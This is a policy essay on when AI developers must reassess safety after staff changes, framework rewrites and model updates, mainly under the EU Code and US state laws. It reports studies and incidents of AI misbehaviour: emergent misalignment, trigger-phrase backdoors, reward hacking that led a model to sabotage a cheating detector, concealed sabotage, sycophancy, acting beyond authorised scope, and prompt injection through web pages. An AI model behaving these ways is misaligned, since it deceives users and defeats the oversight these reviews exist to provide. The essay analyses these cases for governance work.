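The examples don't mention resignations or team mergers, but they aren't exhaustive, and a staff change could meet the general test. If the one engineer who understands Larkfield's filter leaves, the filter is likely to become less effective, which the third example already covers. If Larkfield's framework relies on the head of safety to stop releases, and she leaves when nobody else can do this, Larkfield can no longer follow the framework. An orderly handover to an experienced deputy would probably meet neither condition.

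Leaving this judgement to the developer is a weakness, because the managers who decided on a reorganisation will seldom conclude that they have materially undermined their own framework. If Larkfield assessed its framework in June, merged its teams in July and decided that the merger had not materially undermined the framework, it could wait eleven months before it had to assess it again.

Once an assessment is due, it would be fairly good at finding staffing problems. The developer has to consider whether its processes suit its models now and over the next 12 months. It also has to list each time it failed to follow the framework, explain why, and plan how to prevent further failures. If two analysts were doing the work of nine and missing the one-day deadline, that should appear in the list.

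The AI Office may also learn of a reorganisation through an update to the developer's framework. A signatory must describe in its framework how it allocates responsibility for risk, and must keep that description up to date. Each update must include a note of what changed and why, and the signatory must give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming the update. If, under Larkfield's framework, the head of safety reports to the chief executive, moving her under the head of research would make the description out of date, but replacing her in the same post would not. A vaguely worded framework might not need updating after either change, which gives developers a small incentive to write vaguely.

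### When managers rewrite the framework

Managers can also change the rules that staff work under without changing the staff. In California, and from January 2027 in New York and Illinois, a large frontier developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change. A developer could relax a rule on the first of the month, release a model under the relaxed rule on the tenth, and publish the change and its justification on the thirtieth.

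In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Because the company published the new policy, critics such as the Future of Life Institute could compare the versions and object, but the new rules stayed in force.

A rewrite like this can weaken older assessments. Suppose Larkfield judged Heron's risk acceptable partly because its framework required it to withdraw the model if the filter began to fail. If managers later delete that rule, the report's conclusion loses one of its reasons, although its test results are all still accurate. Someone should search the existing reports for statements that depend on the deleted text. The search might take an afternoon, but neither the 30-day rule nor the Code's note of changes clearly requires it.

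Rewrites can also tighten the rules. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began revising its framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyber capabilities. New monitoring alone added about 20% in computing overhead. By then Heidecke and Agarwal, who had both led safety work under the old framework, had left. Newcomers may see faults that their predecessors had stopped noticing, but they may also remove a precaution because nobody is left to explain it.

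Most frameworks make few promises about people that managers could break. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 20% on risk governance, which covers who makes decisions, who challenges them and who audits them. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would have scored 75%, so higher scores were achievable.

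Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. Far fewer had a post whose holder could challenge that decision. Eight scored zero for having an executive risk officer. Only Anthropic scored well, with 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, who approved relevant training and release decisions and monitored whether the policy had enough resources. OpenAI scored 90% for its advisory committee, the Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders could make decisions without it.

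The study's researchers acknowledge that they scored written commitments, which may differ from practice, and that the scoring took some judgement. The study also predates Anthropic's rewrite. Its scores can also miss a change of safety staff. Heidecke's departure would not have changed OpenAI's score, because the company's framework never promised an independent head of safety.

This makes the framework a poor basis for a rule about staff. If a regulator required notice only when a post named in the framework became vacant, the companies with the most detailed promises would have the most paperwork. Anthropic would have had to report the loss of its Responsible Scaling Officer, while most of its competitors would have had nothing to report.

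### Approval, notice of vacancies or no rule

The case against a rule is that companies need to hire, promote and reorganise people, and that their managers know the work better than a regulator does. People leave for many reasons. Heidecke's predecessor, Lilian Weng, left in 2024 to help found another AI company. A regulator that treated each departure as a warning would waste time and might discourage a developer from replacing a weak head of safety.

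Without a rule, outsiders depend on the people who leave to speak up. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned with public warnings in February 2026. But an engineer who moves from the filter to a product team has no reason to publish a letter, even though the filter is just as neglected as if the engineer had resigned. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter thought legal protection for whistleblowers still had gaps, and recommended a dedicated channel to the AI Office.

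British regulators must approve senior managers in finance before they take up their posts. A similar rule for managers and safety staff at AI developers would at least ensure that somebody assessed the new person, but it would have serious drawbacks at present. Hardly anyone has an established record in these jobs, so a regulator would have little to judge candidates by. The post might stay empty or be filled temporarily while the regulator decided. Vetting staff also carries the same political danger as vetting owners, since a government could refuse to approve cautious safety staff.

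Requiring a regulator's approval also encourages companies to appoint people only to satisfy the rule. Some English homecare providers hire an experienced manager just long enough to get registered. An AI developer could likewise win approval by appointing a respected researcher as head of safety, but give her no power over releases.

Requiring notice of a vacancy is much less burdensome and blocks nothing, but a rule that covered only empty posts would have missed most of what happened at OpenAI. Jain took over as interim head at once, so there was no vacancy to report. More importantly, someone who also ran research now oversaw safety, and new people were responsible for the preparedness work. A useful rule would therefore apply to tasks rather than job titles. The developer would tell the regulator when nobody is responsible for running the dangerous-capability tests, stopping a release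 or maintaining a safeguard that an assessment relies on, and when any of these tasks passes to someone who also has a product to launch.

The rule would still intrude slightly on management. The developer would not have to explain why anyone left, which matters when the reason is illness or a private dispute. It could restructure however and whenever it liked. If two people can already do each task, one resignation leaves no task uncovered and requires no notice, so the rule would give companies a reason to train deputies.

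There is little evidence that such a rule would prevent harm. Research on American nursing homes links frequent changes of administrator to worse care but doesn't show which causes the other, and nobody has published even a link of this kind for AI developers. The argument for notice is that it takes little work. A short message naming the engineer's replacement would prompt a few days of new tests on the filter, and if the filter now stops only 80% of attacks, Larkfield would find out before its attackers do.

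## Judging a change to the model

Several AI rules expressly call for new safety documents when a developer changes its model. Under the EU Code, a developer may have to finish a new assessment before it releases an update. California requires a new report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" model, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027. Deciding which updates need new documents is hard because developers change their models constantly and the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect.

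### How a change makes old results wrong

Suppose Larkfield makes five changes to Heron over a summer, starting with further training on conversations that customers rated highly. Training adjusts the weights, and the same weights produce Heron's knowledge of chemistry, its tone and its refusals, so engineers can't be sure that changing one will leave the others unchanged. If customers tend to give refusals low ratings, Heron may learn to refuse less often, including when it should refuse.

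Larkfield then lets Heron search the web and run code. The weights stay the same, but Heron had neither tool in the original laboratory tests. It can now look up missing steps and check its calculations, so it might help with five of the twelve tasks instead of three. The tools also expose it to new attacks, since a web page can contain hidden instructions that Heron may follow.

More computing power at answer time has a similar effect, because the model can reason for longer or try several times. Suppose Heron solves a hacking task in 5% of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will usually record a failure. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute had models attack simulated networks and found that letting them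 use 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) instead of 10 million improved their results by up to 59%. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the company's legal duties, accordingly treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Larkfield also rewrites the system prompt, the instructions it places before every conversation. This takes a minute and needs no training, but it can change how Heron behaves with every customer. The 400 runs in which Heron never hid its actions took place under the old instructions.

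Finally, biology students complain that the filter blocks their homework. The filter gives each request a danger score and blocks anything above 0.7, so Larkfield raises the cutoff to 0.9. This lets more homework through, but Larkfield measured the filter's 98% success rate at the old cutoff, and some of the attacks it blocked then will now get through.

Changing a safeguard can also make an old report overstate the risk. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers ran 10,000 machine-written attacks against a version of Claude. About 86% succeeded against the model alone, and 4.4% succeeded after the researchers added filters trained to spot dangerous requests and answers.

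### What further training does to safety

Qi, Zeng and colleagues published the classic study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, in 2023. They fine-tuned two models that refused most harmful requests, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2, by training them further on a small set of examples. They put 330 harmful requests to each model before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 graded the answers. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, raised the share of its answers with the worst grade from about 2% to nearly 90%.

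A developer would not sabotage its own model like that, so the other result is more relevant to ordinary updates. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on a standard set of harmless instructions, the share of worst-grade answers rose from about 5% to just over 30%. Both models are long obsolete, and developers now usually mix safety examples into later training, so a modern update would probably not produce numbers like these. But the study showed that a model can become less safe even when its new training data is harmless.

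In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues showed that narrow training can cause broad bad behaviour, which they call emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. They then asked it eight questions that were unrelated to code and chosen to bring out bad behaviour. The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or suggesting that a bored user try something dangerous. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

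The researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user wanted the code for a security class. That model stayed well behaved, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code caused the misalignment, rather than the code itself. They trained another model to write insecure code only when the request contained a certain phrase. It gave misaligned answers mainly when the phrase appeared, so a tester who didn't know the phrase could have judged the model safe. In the version *Nature* published in January 2026, the researchers reported misaligned answers in up to half of cases for some models.

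Training can make a model misbehave more widely even when the developer hasn't deliberately trained it on bad code. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment using coding exercises from Anthropic's own training. The model could get full marks by cheating, for instance by making the program exit before the checks ran, and the researchers gave it documents that described such cheats. Once it had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave elsewhere. When they asked it to work on code for a tool to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of runs.

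They then gave the model ordinary safety training based on conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in tests that resembled conversations, but still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted on its own. A developer that repeated only its conversational tests would have concluded that the problem was gone.

Further training can also repair a model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that training on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore normal behaviour in a misaligned model. In the Anthropic study, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those exercises removed most of the wider misbehaviour, apparently because the model no longer associated cheating with being bad.

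Comparisons between released versions give mixed results. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) reported that, in conversations representative of real use, 2.1% of the reasoning model's responses showed signs of deception, down from 4.8% for its predecessor, o3. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reported an overall rate of misaligned behaviour about as low as the previous version's, but found the new model somewhat better at concealing sabotage and more likely to act without permission when operating a computer. In July, OpenAI found that some behaviour had got worse with GPT-5.6.

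All three comparisons come from the companies that sell the models, and none measured every tendency that could matter. They still make it hard to argue that updates normally preserve safety or that they normally erode it. Opus 4.6 was about as safe as its predecessor on average but worse in two respects, which the average alone would not show.

OpenAI does not seem to assume that safety carries over when a model changes. In August 2026 it kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on hold while it used smaller runs to see how models would behave and to validate its safeguards. It did this well before any release. A developer that waits until the model is finished may find a problem when it is expensive to fix.

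### GPT-4o, Grok and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained why an update had made its model flatter users too much. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The updated model did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and launched it anyway.

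Running the same tests again would not have helped much, because the update had passed them. The warning came from people who used the model without a checklist. The case therefore supports open-ended testing after an update more than it supports repeating the whole old assessment.

xAI changed the instructions for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, without retraining the model, and on 8 July 2025 it began praising Hitler and posting antisemitic remarks. xAI later said the fault lay in code that was separate from the underlying language model and had been live for 16 hours. xAI had told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who were politically correct, and that it should match the tone of the post it was answering, and when users posted extremist material, Grok replied with more of the same.

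An assessment of Grok's weights from the week before would have been just as accurate the week after, but it would not have helped predict this problem. Anyone deciding whether an update needs review should therefore examine the prompt and the surrounding software as well as the model file. xAI might have caught the problem by testing the new instructions on a few hundred hostile posts, which would probably have taken less than a day.

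OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. Later that month it shelved the planned October release of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the new model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The change looks small from the version number, so a company that relied on its assessment of GPT-6 Astra might have released the new model.

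But outsiders don't know what changed between the two versions. The new training may have caused the fault, or better tests may have revealed one that the released model could also have. This is a reason to run any new test on the old version as well. If both versions fail, the developer learns that its earlier assessment was wrong and has to deal with a fault in a model that customers are already using.

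### When the EU Code requires an updated report

The EU Code covers changes like these in Measure 7.6, quoted here from the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the official document. A developer that has signed the Code must update its model report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risk "has been materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds.

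| Ground for an update | How it might arise with Heron |
|---|---|
| A condition that the developer listed in advance has come true | The filter stops fewer than 95% of new attacks |
| The model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed materially, or will | Heron gets further training, a code tool or much more computing power per answer |
| Its use has changed materially, or will | Heron goes into a product for automated laboratories |
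| A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one | A rival's similar model helps someone to break into a hospital's network |
| New developments suggest that the assessment was inaccurate | Researchers find a better way to draw out abilities, and Heron now helps with six of the twelve tasks |

The last two rows can apply when Larkfield has changed nothing, so a frozen model can still need a new report.

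The first row depends on Measure 7.2, which requires the developer's original report to set out the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. Barrett and colleagues proposed something similar for safety cases. The requirement makes the developer name these conditions before it has a product launch to protect, and it gives the AI Office something definite to check later. According to its framework, OpenAI records such conditions, with advice from its Safety Advisory Group and, where appropriate, outside experts.

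The list is useful only if its conditions are specific enough to check. A developer can tell when "the filter stops fewer than 95% of new attacks" has become true, but "our safeguards become inadequate" only restates the question of whether the safeguards still work. Outsiders may not be able to tell which kind of condition a developer has written, because the AI Office gets the full report while the public gets at most a summary, which need only describe the results and the safeguards at a high level.

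If a deliberate change triggers the update, the developer must finish the new report and the full assessment behind it before putting the changed model on the market. The full assessment can reuse any part of the earlier one that is still appropriate, so in practice it can be a scoped review. After giving Heron a code tool, for example, Larkfield would have to consider every serious risk again, but it could keep its old results on how well the model persuades people if the tool made no difference to them.

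Other updates must follow within a reasonable time. The developer normally sends the AI Office an updated report within five business days of confirming it. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can take up to 15 business days to submit a report, but must immediately provide an interim version with its reasons for going ahead.

As with framework assessments, the developer decides whether a change is material, and it may have no grounds for concern only because it hasn't looked. The Code partly deals with this by requiring lighter, often automated, tests throughout a model's life. The developer decides when to run them, for example by date, by amount of training or when the model gets new tools. If the results look worrying, the developer has to assess further. For Larkfield, a light overnight test after every update would be a sensible way to identify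 the updates that need further assessment.

The GPT-4o and Grok cases didn't test these rules, because the EU's duties for such models began only on 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Even if the duties had applied, the Code might not have required either developer to update its model report. The report must include the system prompt, so xAI's change would have made it out of date, but Measure 7.6 requires an update only if a change undermines the case on systemic risks such as cyber attacks or large-scale manipulation. A developer could argue that flattery and offensive posts, however harmful, aren't systemic risks.

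### The six-month update

A developer must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for any of its most capable models on the market. The developer can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than another for every risk identified.

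The first exception to the six-month rule is narrower than it looks, because it sets no threshold for how much the model must have changed and compares the model with the last report, not the previous version. The ordinary trigger depends on a *material* change, so Larkfield could make ten small updates to Heron and decide each time that nothing material had happened. But Heron would still have changed since the last report, so if it is among Larkfield's most capable models, the six-month update would be due. The rule does not cover older and weaker models, although some of them may have more users.

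Companies lobbied against fixed dates while the Code was still a draft. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to a proposed duty to report every six months on whether a developer was following its framework and whether the framework was adequate. It argued that this would divert safety engineers to "redundant documentation", and that developers should update model reports only after major shifts in risk. This objection is fair for a model that has barely changed, but weaker for one that has had six months of updates, because without a fixed date nobody checks for a major shift until the developer has already noticed one.

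### The "similarly safe or safer" route

Appendix 2 of the Code lets a developer argue that a model needs less scrutiny because it is no more dangerous than one already assessed. The argument applies to one risk at a time, so an updated Heron could qualify for less scrutiny on biological risk but not on cyber risk.

The older model, which the Code calls a safe reference model, must meet three conditions. First, it must have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, or have gone through the full assessment with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office. Second, the developer must know enough about how it works, a condition the Code treats as met for the developer's own models. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risk is unacceptable.

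The developer then has to show three things. First, the developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm. Second, the new model scores no higher than the reference on light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. Third, the developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

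If a model qualifies for a given risk, the developer doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk or give outside researchers special access after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer also doesn't have to provide the six-monthly update. The developer must still justify the comparison in its report. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

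The route is much better for comparing abilities than tendencies. The developer must provide benchmark scores for abilities, but for tendencies it only has to be unaware of any dangerous difference. Betley and colleagues' insecure-code model presumably gained no dangerous abilities from 6,000 examples of bad code, and its developer would not have known that its tendencies had changed until somebody asked it unrelated questions. OpenAI could not have used the route for loss of control with GPT-6.1 Astra, because its tests had revealed the problem. A company with the same model that had not run those tests might have thought that it could use the route.

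A developer could answer that emergent misalignment is now well known, so a change in tendencies after narrow training is reasonably foreseeable. I think that is the better reading, but the AI Office should say so rather than leave each developer to work it out.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, a developer's further training of its own model never legally creates a new model, even after release. The developer is still subject to Measure 7.6, which depends on whether the risk has changed, not on whether the model counts as new.

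Different rules apply when another company modifies the model. Suppose Tern, an invented software firm, fine-tunes Heron for its own customers. The underlying test is whether Tern has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that the Commission assumes it has if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. If Tern can't find out or estimate the original figure and the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations.

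Above the threshold, Tern becomes a provider, the Act's word for a company responsible for a model. Its paperwork on training data and copyright then has to cover only what it added. But if the model carries systemic risk, Tern must meet all the duties for such models and notify the Commission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies will cross this threshold only in exceptional circumstances. That spares thousands of small firms from duties they could not carry out. But computing power is a poor measure of safety. If the 6,000 insecure-code examples averaged 500 tokens each and the original training used 10 trillion tokens, the fine-tuning used less than a millionth of the original computing power, so Tern could ruin Heron's behaviour and stay far below the threshold.

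If anyone is then responsible, it is Larkfield. Under the Code, developers should use safeguards that can withstand fine-tuning attacks, and should treat a material change in how others integrate the model as grounds for an update. Larkfield can monitor what Tern does if the fine-tuning happens on Larkfield's servers, but not if it has published the weights.

The AI Act's rule on "substantial modification" applies to AI systems, rather than models, in uses the Act calls high-risk, such as sorting job applications. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new conformity assessment to check that it meets those requirements. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

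If Tern built Heron into recruitment software and later adapted the software for a new purpose, such as deciding whom to dismiss, the software would probably need a new assessment under this rule once the duties for high-risk systems begin to apply. The rule exempts changes that the provider of a continually learning system planned and documented at the start, much as American regulators can approve changes to medical devices in advance. It is more precise than the rules for frontier models, partly because a recruitment tool has a stated purpose that a change can depart from, while Heron will answer questions about almost anything.

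### "Substantially modified" in three American states

None of the three state laws defines a substantially modified model. California leaves the definition to the developer. SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a large developer's safety framework to describe how the developer determines when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report.

New York copied the arrangement, but the bill that rewrote its law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires developers to describe their approach "in detail", which California does not. The Illinois General Assembly used almost the same words as California. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), written after the governor signed the Illinois bill, notes that the term remains undefined.

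Developers are well placed to define a substantial modification because they know their models. A large developer must also comply with its own framework, so a definition it has published binds it. Suppose Larkfield writes that a model is substantially modified if its score on any dangerous-capability test rises by ten points. A twelve-point rise then requires a new report. But under that definition Larkfield could rewrite the system prompt or loosen the filter as often as it liked without reporting anything. It could also define the term so loosely that no update would clearly qualify.

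Smaller frontier developers must also publish a report for a substantially modified model, but they don't have to publish a framework, so they don't have to define "substantially modified" in writing. Their reports contain only basic facts, such as the model's languages and intended uses, and no risk assessments. Illinois's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), but large developers don't have to publish a framework until a year later. The delay should matter little in practice, since California already requires one.

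The state laws also require less than the EU Code when a change does count. A large developer must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework, and can publish the summary on the day of release. If its framework calls for no new tests after an update, the developer can say so in its report, though critics can then object that it did too little.

Some models fall outside the duty. OpenAI did not have to publish a transparency report on GPT-6.1 Astra because it had not "deployed" the model, which means making it available to somebody else. It must still send California regular summaries of any assessments of the risk from internal use. New York's original law also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final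 version leaves them out. If Larkfield replaced Heron with a cheaper distilled model, New York might not treat it as a frontier model, even if it could provide most of the dangerous information that Heron could.

A series of modifications can also bring a model under these laws for the first time. The threshold of 10^26 operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. A developer that trained a model with 0.9 × 10^26 operations and used another 0.2 × 10^26 to improve it would exceed the threshold. This is one of the few places where the law adds up successive changes.

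### What developers' own frameworks require

Developers wrote their own rules on re-testing before any law required them, and some of the early rules were more precise than the statutes. Two used effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods.

| Framework | What made new tests due |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | A sixfold rise in effective compute, or three months of progress in fine-tuning |
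| Anthropic, October 2024 | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A frontier release, a significant change in how it deployed a model, or an update with an unexpectedly significant gain in capability |

Google described its intervals as an aim rather than a promise. Its rule and Anthropic's both dealt with small updates directly, because enough months of fine-tuning made new tests due even if no single change was large. OpenAI's rule was better at covering new tools and new kinds of access, but it relied on some quicker check first, because a developer can hardly discover an *unexpectedly* significant gain without testing for it.

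None of these triggers would clearly have applied to Grok's new instructions or to the GPT-4o update. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, OpenAI promised to publish test findings with each frontier model release. The GPT-4o update came ten days later without a new system card. OpenAI did not regard the update as a new frontier model, so it had not broken its promise, but the update went to hundreds of millions of people.

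The numerical triggers have since become less prominent. Google now refers to regular tests, and Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite relies on recurring risk reports that cover its models together. These reports should reveal accumulated changes, but a bad update could be in use for months before the next report. Under OpenAI's governance framework, risk assessment may take place throughout a model's life, and models within its scope go through a set of scalable tests before deployment. The company has been rewriting its safety rules since August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so its triggers may change again.

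### Full re-testing or an argument from equivalence

The case for repeating the whole assessment is that nobody can yet predict which parts of a model an update will affect. For example, training a model on code changed its responses about enslaving humanity. Reviewers who test only what they expect to have changed will miss such effects.

The case against repeating every test after each change is mostly about time. Under the EU Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most kinds of model test, and a calendar month has about 21. If Larkfield updated Heron every month and repeated everything, its testers would have almost no time for other work and would probably begin to rush. Delay can also be dangerous. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update and xAI removed the offending instructions, and a rule requiring a month of tests before any change would have kept the worse version in use in each case.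 Going back to a version that has already passed should need very little review.

An equivalence argument takes less work because it only has to show that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. But tests can miss a real difference. Heron never hid its actions in 400 test runs. If its true rate of hiding them were 0.75%, it would still produce 400 clean runs about one time in twenty, so the result can't rule out rates up to roughly that level. If an update raised the true rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, the new version would still produce 400 clean runs about one time in seven. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.1%, Larkfield would need around 3,000 clean runs.

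Developers can repeat automated tests, but they cannot feasibly repeat tests in which experts spend days in a laboratory. Arguments that a changed model is equivalent to the original are therefore most convincing for risks that a developer can measure easily and often, and least convincing for rare behaviour or expensive tests. Any mistake in the original assessment also carries over to the conclusion about the changed model.

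Whether an assessor notices the combined effect of many small updates depends partly on which versions are compared. Suppose each update lowers the share of attacks that Heron's filter stops by half a percentage point, and Larkfield tests every version with 1,000 attacks. The expected drop is five attacks, but chance alone typically moves the difference between two such tests by six or seven, so each update looks harmless when compared with the previous version. After seven updates, the filter stops 94.5% of attacks instead of 98%. It then misses 35 more attacks in every 1,000 than the version Larkfield originally assessed, which is about four times the difference that chance would typically produce.

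Appendix 2 appears to require the better comparison. A reference model must itself have completed the full assessment, which rules out a model that skipped parts of it because it resembled an earlier one. On this reading, Larkfield can't use July's version to approve August's and then August's to approve September's. It has to compare each new version with the last one it fully assessed. Banks can avoid the same problem with credit models by comparing each version with the last one they fully validated.

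The exception for models released before the Code is harder to defend. It lets such a model serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, provided nobody has reasonable grounds to think it unsafe. The exception mattered more in 2025 than it does now, because today's leading models are far more capable than any on the market then, and their benchmark scores would be too high to match. It may still matter for small, cheap models, which developers could keep comparing with a 2025 model for years.

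Using a fixed reference takes extra work, because Larkfield must keep the old version, its system prompt, its filter and the test materials in working order. It must also run some new tests on both versions, since attackers' methods will have changed. Storing one old model costs little compared with training a new one, and without the old model Larkfield would have only the old report to compare with.

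## Writing a revalidation rule

Anyone who writes a revalidation rule has to decide what triggers a review, how much of the old assessment to redo, whether the change must wait for the review, who does the checking, and how far the old assessment can be relied on in the meantime. These choices constrain each other. For example, a regulator that requires a review after every update can't also require months of testing each time.

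### Triggers: an event, a date or both

Vietnam's AI law uses events as triggers. According to the law firm Cooley, it requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and again after significant changes. An event trigger prompts a review soon after the change, but only if somebody recognises the change and reports it. Reviews on fixed dates don't depend on anyone's view of what is significant, and they catch slow decline that no single event would reveal. However, a dangerous change may go unreviewed for months until the next date.

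Illinois has the clearest date-based rule for AI developers. Its legislature passed the bill in May 2026 by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records. The annual audits of large developers begin on 1 January 2028. The auditor must:

- decide whether the developer has substantially complied with section 10 of the Act, which covers the safety framework, transparency reports and summaries of risk from internal use;
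- describe any material departure, explain it and recommend improvements;
- assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including the authority of the senior people who carry out the framework.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

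The Act limits the auditor's compliance check to section 10. The duty to report a new owner is in section 18, so an auditor need not check whether Larkfield told the state about its sale. Skadden lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the Act's obligations in general. The Act also doesn't tell auditors to test the model themselves. Cooley expects them to look at whether safeguards work, but if a developer commits to few tests in its framework, auditors will have few to check.

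When audits are annual, a sale doesn't bring the next one forward. Suppose Larkfield's auditor finishes each January, Marlow buys Larkfield in February, and the head of safety loses the power to stop releases in March. The auditor would probably find out the following January, but by then Larkfield might have shipped ten updates with no independent person able to stop them.

If Larkfield gave the power back in December, the auditor might never notice. The Act doesn't specify whether an audit must cover the whole year or only the controls in place during the visit. It also doesn't set a maximum gap between audits. If "annually" means once in each calendar year, a developer could have one audit in January 2028 and the next in December 2029. A better rule would make each audit cover the whole period since the last one and limit the time between audits.

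A sale can trigger an audit at a small developer but not at a large one, even though more people probably use the large developer's models. The audit requirement takes effect 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, which Larkfield would do if a purchase took it over the revenue threshold.

The audits may also not go ahead as planned. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, thinks they make Illinois more exposed to a federal challenge than California or New York. A developer could instead follow a federal standard, if Illinois accepts it and it requires equivalent audits. But OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that a federal law should codify recent state laws, including the Illinois one, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

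The simplest improvement would be to keep the yearly audit and have the auditor return early after any of a few events. The early review would cover only internal controls.

Developers that have signed the EU Code could write such events into their own documents now, because the model report must list foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risk would fail. Nothing in the European Commission's text limits the list to technical conditions. Larkfield could declare its report void in either of these cases:

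- Another company gains the power to appoint most of Larkfield's directors and does not confirm within 30 days that it will keep the nine analysts and the head of safety's veto.
- For more than 14 days, nobody outside research and product development has had the power to stop a release.

If either condition were met, Larkfield would have grounds to update the report and have to do so within a reasonable time. A plainer condition, such as "Larkfield has a new owner", would be easier to check, but it would void the report even if the new owner changed nothing. The main weakness is that a developer expecting a sale has little reason to volunteer a condition that might worry buyers. If Larkfield included one and Marlow later deleted it, the AI Office should see the deletion, because each updated report must list what changed and why.

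### How large the review should be

Whether a review is worth its cost depends mainly on how likely it is that the change invalidated the assessment. Suppose, as an invented example, that a failure would cost $1 billion, the level of property damage above which Illinois counts a risk as catastrophic. A full review would cost $15 million, including the cost of delay, and would avert the failure in 50% of the cases where the change invalidated the assessment. A scoped review would cost $3 million and avert it in 40% of those cases. Notification alone would cost almost nothing but would not avert the failure.

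Let p be the chance that the change broke the assessment. A full review saves, on average, p × 50% × $1,000 million, so its net gain in millions of dollars is 500p − 15. A scoped review has a net gain of 400p − 3, so it pays for itself once p exceeds 3/400, or 0.75%. The full review becomes the better choice once p exceeds 12%, because its extra benefit of 100p is then greater than its extra cost of 12.

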